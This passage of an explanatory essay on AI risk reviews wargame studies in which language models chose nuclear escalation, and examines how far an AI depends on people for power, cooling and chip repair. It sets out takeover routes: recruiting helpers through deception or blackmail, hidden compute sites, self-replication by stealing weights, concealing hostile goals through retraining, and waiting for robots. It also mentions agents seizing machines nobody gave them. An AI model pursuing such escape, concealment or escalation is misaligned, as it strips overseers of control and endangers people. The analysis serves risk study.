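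Some models launched less often than others. When victory was already certain, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English. Sonnet never launched when the same instructions were in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons, but Sonnet didn't launch in French either.

Telling Sonnet to write all its analysis in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 percent, while telling it to write in Japanese instead resulted in a rate of 37 percent. Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs where its reasoning mentioned moral or human costs, compared with 11 of the 17 where it did not. That doesn't prove the moral reasoning caused the restraint, because the model may have produced both together.

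Models also gave different answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some answers and neither in others. Models also chose one of these two nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of the time on average) than when advising the United States (about 10 percent). Such differences may partly reflect those countries' real policies.

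### Arkhipov and Petrov

People who trust human restraint often cite two Soviet officers, Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small explosive charges to force the submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow, and the air inside was hot and foul. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo.

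Orlov said that Savitsky got his anger under control, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. This is less dramatic than the popular version, in which three officers had to agree to fire and Arkhipov alone refused. Other Soviet submariners have doubted that Savitsky ever came close to firing. Arkhipov died in 1998 and left little explanation of his part, so nobody can say whether compassion, caution or naval discipline guided him.

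On 26 September 1983, Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when the computers reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he wasn't sure. In later interviews he said that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he didn't want to be responsible for starting a third world war. The warning system had misidentified sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

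Petrov therefore showed both restraint and good judgement about evidence, and a model might have the judgement without the restraint. One of Payne's scenarios resembled his situation, because intelligence reports warned of an imminent nuclear attack. In one game, Claude noted that the reports had significant gaps and that acting on them could start the predicted war, and it opened by pulling its forces back. In another game with the same warning, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn, though GPT-5.2 had already spent three turns announcing a final nuclear warning. But the models had only the information in the game, whereas Petrov could compare the alarm with radar data.

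Petrov corrected a machine's error, but people have also caused false alarms. In November 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. On the B-59, if Orlov remembered correctly, heat, exhaustion and fear nearly caused a disaster. The foul air would not have affected a machine in Savitsky's place, but the machine might have had no colleague like Arkhipov to consult, or only a copy of itself.

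We can't infer from these two cases how often people hold back. We know about them because no war followed, and Payne notes that the whole record since 1945 has the same problem. Human reluctance to use nuclear weapons may be strong, or it may not yet have been tested hard enough.

### From a game to a real decision

A model may behave differently if it believes its decisions are real. Rivera and colleagues told their models that actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation, but the models may have guessed it was one because the countries were named after colours. Touchent found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered once the question became a move in a game. So models may show more restraint in a real crisis than these launch rates suggest. But someone who wanted a model's help with a real attack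 could present the attack as a game, as the hackers of 2025 told Claude they were testing defences.

Human players don't face real deaths in a simulation either, so they may also lose some of their restraint. Rivera and colleagues cite research in which wargames that relied heavily on computers were more likely to end in nuclear use, possibly because the players felt the weight of their decisions less. In a survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Comparing models in a game with leaders in a real crisis is therefore unfair. A better test would give experts and models the same nuclear scenarios, and Jensen and colleagues recommend collecting expert answers to their own scenarios.

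Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models teach us about models, not about people. They suggest that the models escalate because they learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence requires it, and express their doubts in private. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't account for why models presumably trained on many of the same books behaved so differently from one another.

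According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI could still influence those decisions through its advice, and a leader with only minutes to decide may accept that advice without much thought. One suggestion, from the LessWrong post, is to let AI block escalation but never start it. That might provide another check on a launch, as Arkhipov did, but a government would probably reject a system that could also stop it from retaliating.

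## What an AI would still need people for: power, chips and hands

OpenAI could shut down the agents behind the July 2026 attack because they ran on its own computers. Every AI model needs machines that people own, power, cool and repair, so an AI that attacked people in general would be attacking its own suppliers. How much this protects people depends on how soon losing each supply would affect the AI and whether it could find another source.

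### What keeps a data centre running

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, is one of the world's largest AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that its computers could draw 946 megawatts in August 2026. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). By November, Colossus 2 had fallen to second place, behind a site at New Carlisle with 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI infers many of these figures from satellite pictures of cooling equipment, and about one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4.

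The site would run out of electricity first. Its owner, Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, and put batteries next to the building. Other companies' workers have to keep gas flowing to the turbines. If the gas stopped and the grid couldn't make up the difference, the batteries would cover the shortfall only briefly. Running the computers for one day takes about 22,700 megawatt-hours, and a battery the size of a shipping container holds roughly four, so storing a day's supply would take more than 5,000 such batteries.

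Developers of the largest planned AI campuses intend to build and run their own power supply off the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). A blackout elsewhere wouldn't affect such a campus, and a grid operator couldn't switch it off. A campus that burned gas would still need people to deliver the gas.

Cooling is nearly as urgent, because almost all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. Colossus 2 has well over a hundred chillers and several large banks of fans, which technicians have to maintain. If all of them failed, the chips would slow down and then switch themselves off, probably within minutes. Even ordinary midday heat made speed vary by 1 to 2 percent over the day when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

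Cutting the outside network connection would leave the AI running but unable to reach anyone. This may be the best option for people trying to stop an attack, since it leaves $36 billion of equipment undamaged. SpaceXAI, which owns the site, could also switch it off. But Anthropic and the software company Cursor use the site too, so SpaceXAI might hesitate to do that over a possible false alarm.

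### How long the chips would last

Repairs are much less urgent. Meta trained the Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Over 54 days it counted 419 unexpected interruptions, of which 148 came from faulty GPUs and 72 from their memory. If each of those 220 faults had meant a dead chip, the yearly loss would have been

220 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percent. At that rate, half the chips would still be working after seven years. The true loss was probably lower, because an interruption shows only that the training run stopped, and some faults clear after a restart.

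But a site without repair crews could shrink faster than this, because one bad chip can put a whole server out of use. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a project that used 60 servers with eight chips each and kept four more servers as spares. Hardware failed almost every week, and each time the team replaced the whole server. Without repairs, the spares would have lasted about a month. If each of Meta's 220 faults had permanently removed a server of eight chips, about half the servers would have been left after a year.

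Newer figures are better. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Faults in the GPUs' processors or main memory caused 205 of them. The paper gives an average of 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, and assuming eight GPUs to a server, 678 interruptions would take about 74 days. If each of the 205 faults meant a dead GPU, the loss would be about 3 percent a year.

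Meta's Llama 3 team had to intervene significantly by hand only three times in the 54 days. The software dealt with failures by working around the broken machines and restarting the job, but it couldn't replace a part. In the later job, wrong calculations caused 37 interruptions, and tracing them to seven servers took between several hours and several days each time. A capable AI might find such faults faster, but someone would still have to remove the faulty server from its rack.

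Chip failures disrupt training more than they disrupt ordinary use. In a conventional training run, one failed chip stops all the others. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and need up to ten minutes to recover, leaving only 44 percent of the time for useful work. Their new method raises that to 80 percent. Each copy of a finished model needs only a few chips, so a failed chip stops only the copies running on it. An AI without repair crews could therefore keep attacking long after it had lost the ability to train a successor.

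It also could not grow without new chips. Nvidia designs the chips in Colossus 2, but other companies make them, in factories that need specialised machines and materials from several countries. Even a state finds this supply chain hard to replace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a centre in Inner Mongolia that uses chips from the Chinese company Huawei has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

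### Dependence as a barrier

In a 2025 study of whether AI could cause human extinction, RAND treated an AI's dependence on people as one barrier among several. Michael Vermeer, the study's lead author, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. They concluded that some people would probably survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover.

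Two other routes looked possible, though extremely hard. A combination of diseases might kill nearly everyone if the AI could also reach communities that had isolated themselves. Or the AI could make the planet uninhabitable by secretly mass-producing very powerful greenhouse gases.

Vermeer lists four things an AI would need to do to cause human extinction. It would have to make extinction its goal, get control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and keep operating without human support. The fourth is necessary because killing the survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse. The AI would therefore depend on human help at first and later have to do without it. Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked any of the four would fail, but he also finds it plausible that someone could build one with all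 four, perhaps without meaning to.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that warns about such dangers, objects that RAND set the wrong test. In its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, it points out that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that gained control in this way could take as long as it liked over its next steps.

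The example supports only part of the argument. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was in the country and could occupy it, whereas a program has no soldiers. But the Germans then relied heavily on Dutch officials and workers who stayed in their jobs. Conquerors have often depended on the people they conquered, so an AI's need for human labour wouldn't by itself keep the people it relied on free.

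In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on institutions rather than AI's physical needs. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, as electricity took decades to transform manufacturing. Austin ML Journal Club's summary of the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), stresses their distinction between intelligence and control over the environment. In their view, a capable system gains power over the world only as people adopt it and give it things to run. They expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI.

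Some of this has held up well. Luna, the agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, still needed Andon Labs to step in over employment law. But agents can also gain access without being adopted, as the agents in July did when they took over machines that nobody had given them. Construction also isn't taking decades. SpaceXAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and 16 months later the site had reached 946 megawatts.

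A 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, says Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it doesn't make the essay wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their argument is partly a prescription. People would have to keep choosing to stay in control, even when handing over more decisions was profitable.

### Recruiting people

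An AI that couldn't do physical work itself might recruit people to do it. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky lists several ways to recruit them, including deception, blackmail and sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. He imagines the AIs giving their allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money. The allies would then rent servers and buy property for what he calls an "AI headquarters". Because the property would officially belong to people, the authorities might not notice anything wrong. The Existential Risk Observatory adds that an AI could steal from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire the workers it needed.

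Others expect persuasion alone to be enough. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), a survey of these debates, quotes the claim that an AI with a perfect understanding of people would gain vast power just by sending emails or writing tweets. There is little evidence for persuasion on that scale. Cicero was less persuasive than human players, though its language model was small, and in Anthropic's lunchroom it was mostly people who manipulated the AI.

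Paying people looks far more practical than charming them. Luna, an AI, already has three employees who follow its instructions for wages. They know it is an AI, and a human company backs it. But an electrician wiring a warehouse doesn't usually investigate who owns it, so a hostile AI might need very few people who knew its purpose. Any of them could still report it or demand more money.

The helpers might not need much skill either. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as those using only the internet. AISI tested this in a real laboratory. An AI that could coach amateurs would have many more people to choose from than one that needed trained biologists.

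A secret AI headquarters could not be as large as Colossus 2, which is visible from space, but it might not need to be. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's computing power at 2.2 × 10²¹ operations per second. If each AI copy needs 10¹⁴, as Karnofsky assumed, the site could run 22 million copies, or about 23,000 per megawatt. A 50-megawatt site could run over a million, or about 120,000 on Cotra's central estimate. Epoch AI says data centres below 100 megawatts are harder to find. The number of operations a copy needs is still a guess, but if Karnofsky is roughly right, a medium-sized industrial building could house a large organisation of AI copies.

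### Spreading copies

An AI could also try to copy itself to computers its developer doesn't control. AISI uses a set of tasks called RepliBench to test the skills this would take. A model would have to obtain money and computing power, get its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of the developer's systems, install them elsewhere and keep the new copy running.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows success in the institute's self-replication tests rising from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in the two years to 2025. The report stresses that these gains come from controlled, simplified environments. In an earlier round, models could already rent cloud servers and steal weights with only simple protection, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies require and to set up copies that would survive for long.

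The tests cover separate skills, and some of the banks and cloud services in them are simulations. As AISI points out, a model that failed them probably couldn't replicate, but a model that passed every one might still fail at the whole job. Suppose each of the four stages succeeded 60 percent of the time, independently of the others. All four would then succeed in

0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13

or about one attempt in eight. A model that could retry quietly would do better, and one that set off an alarm at the first failure would do worse. The best models have also improved a great deal at hacking since these tests, so the 2025 results probably understate what they could do now.

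A model's size is a practical obstacle to copying it. Salpekar and colleagues mention a model with two trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, these would take up two terabytes and need about four and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The private dataset that OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face was about 2,700 times smaller. Defenders would have a good chance of noticing a two-terabyte transfer if they were watching. The copy would also need about a dozen of the most advanced chips to run, so a laptop couldn't run it, but two rented servers might be enough.

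An AI that spread itself in this way would still depend on people, but one company could no longer decide to shut it down. Hundreds of server owners in different countries might each have to find and remove a copy, and any copy they missed could spread again.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the International AI Safety Report 2026's judgement that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The report came out months before the break-in at Hugging Face, but OpenAI never lost the ability to switch off the agents involved, so the judgement still seems right about shutdown.

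### Waiting for robots

Perhaps the simplest plan for hostile AIs is to wait. In one of Karnofsky's scenarios, they mostly behave themselves while companies and armies put them in charge of more and more cars, robots and weapons, because those organizations benefit from doing so. The AIs act against people once they no longer need much human help. He also suggests that the AIs could help people manufacture robots with hidden flaws that would let the AIs take control later.

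*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, gives reason to think the wait could be short. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. The paper estimates that the number of AI researchers that the available hardware could run grows about 25-fold a year, because computing power grows 2.5-fold and models become ten times as efficient at using it. Once AI does as much research as people do, a century of technical progress could fit into less than a decade. The paper predicts that this will also lead to explosive industrial growth.

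The same paper warns that progress would be uneven. AI would speed up mathematics and software most, because it can do the work by reasoning or simulation, and would help less where experiments are slow or expensive. Robotics falls in between, because a robot can practise in simulation but must eventually be tested on physical tasks, such as undoing a rusty bolt.

Manufacturing also takes time. If robots could build all the parts of other robots, and their number doubled every year from one million, they would reach three billion, roughly the size of the world's workforce, in about eleven and a half years. If their number doubled every three months, they would get there in less than three years. An AI could keep itself going with far fewer robots, but it would need enough to run mines, power stations and chip factories as well as data centres.

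Present robots are a long way from that. Industrial robots weld parts and carry goods in places that people have arranged around them. *Physical AI* (October 2026), an overview of AI systems that act in the physical world, still calls this an emerging capability. RAND's study held that an attack with a new disease would require large numbers of "generally capable robots". The Existential Risk Observatory replies that hired or deceived people could do the same job, and a commenter on its post thinks drones may already be good enough to spread a disease. The commenter may be right, but such drones still couldn't do repair work such as fixing a gas turbine.

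Waiting has drawbacks for the AI too. Developers now replace their leading models within months, so a model that planned to act in ten years would have to make sure that its successors shared its aims and keep its plan hidden through every round of retraining and testing. Barak and Edelman doubt that anyone can reliably carry out this kind of long-range plan. It would be easier if every generation came out of training with the same hostile goal, because then no single model would have to remember the plan.

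### Harm from a machine that still needs people

For now, an AI that suddenly killed or disabled everyone would also destroy itself. Gas and grid power would probably fail within days if the people who run them stopped working, and then the AI's chips would stop too. An AI that understood this and wanted to keep running would have a strong reason to leave people alive and at work.

This protects people only if the AI predicts correctly and cares about its future. The agents in July spent days acting on a false belief about how their test worked. A system with a narrow goal, such as passing a test by Monday, might give no weight to whether it had electricity afterward. People sometimes disregard their own survival too, as suicide bombers do.

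An attacker also doesn't have to outlive people to do terrible damage. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's view that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own but could still cause considerable devastation if it had harmful programming, access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. Vermeer calls his nuclear scenario cataclysmic, though it falls short of extinction.

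Some kinds of dependence on people would not stop a fast attack. Agents have already taken control of networks in less than a day, whereas a shortage of spare parts would take months or years to stop an AI attacker. Cutting off its power or network access would stop it at once, but only after someone had noticed the attack and decided to act.

An AI also has no supply problem if a government supports it, because a state that runs its own model on its own chips already has the power stations and technicians. Anthropic could shut out the Chinese hackers of 2025 only because they were using its service. If a state ran its own model, outsiders could switch it off only by attacking the country.
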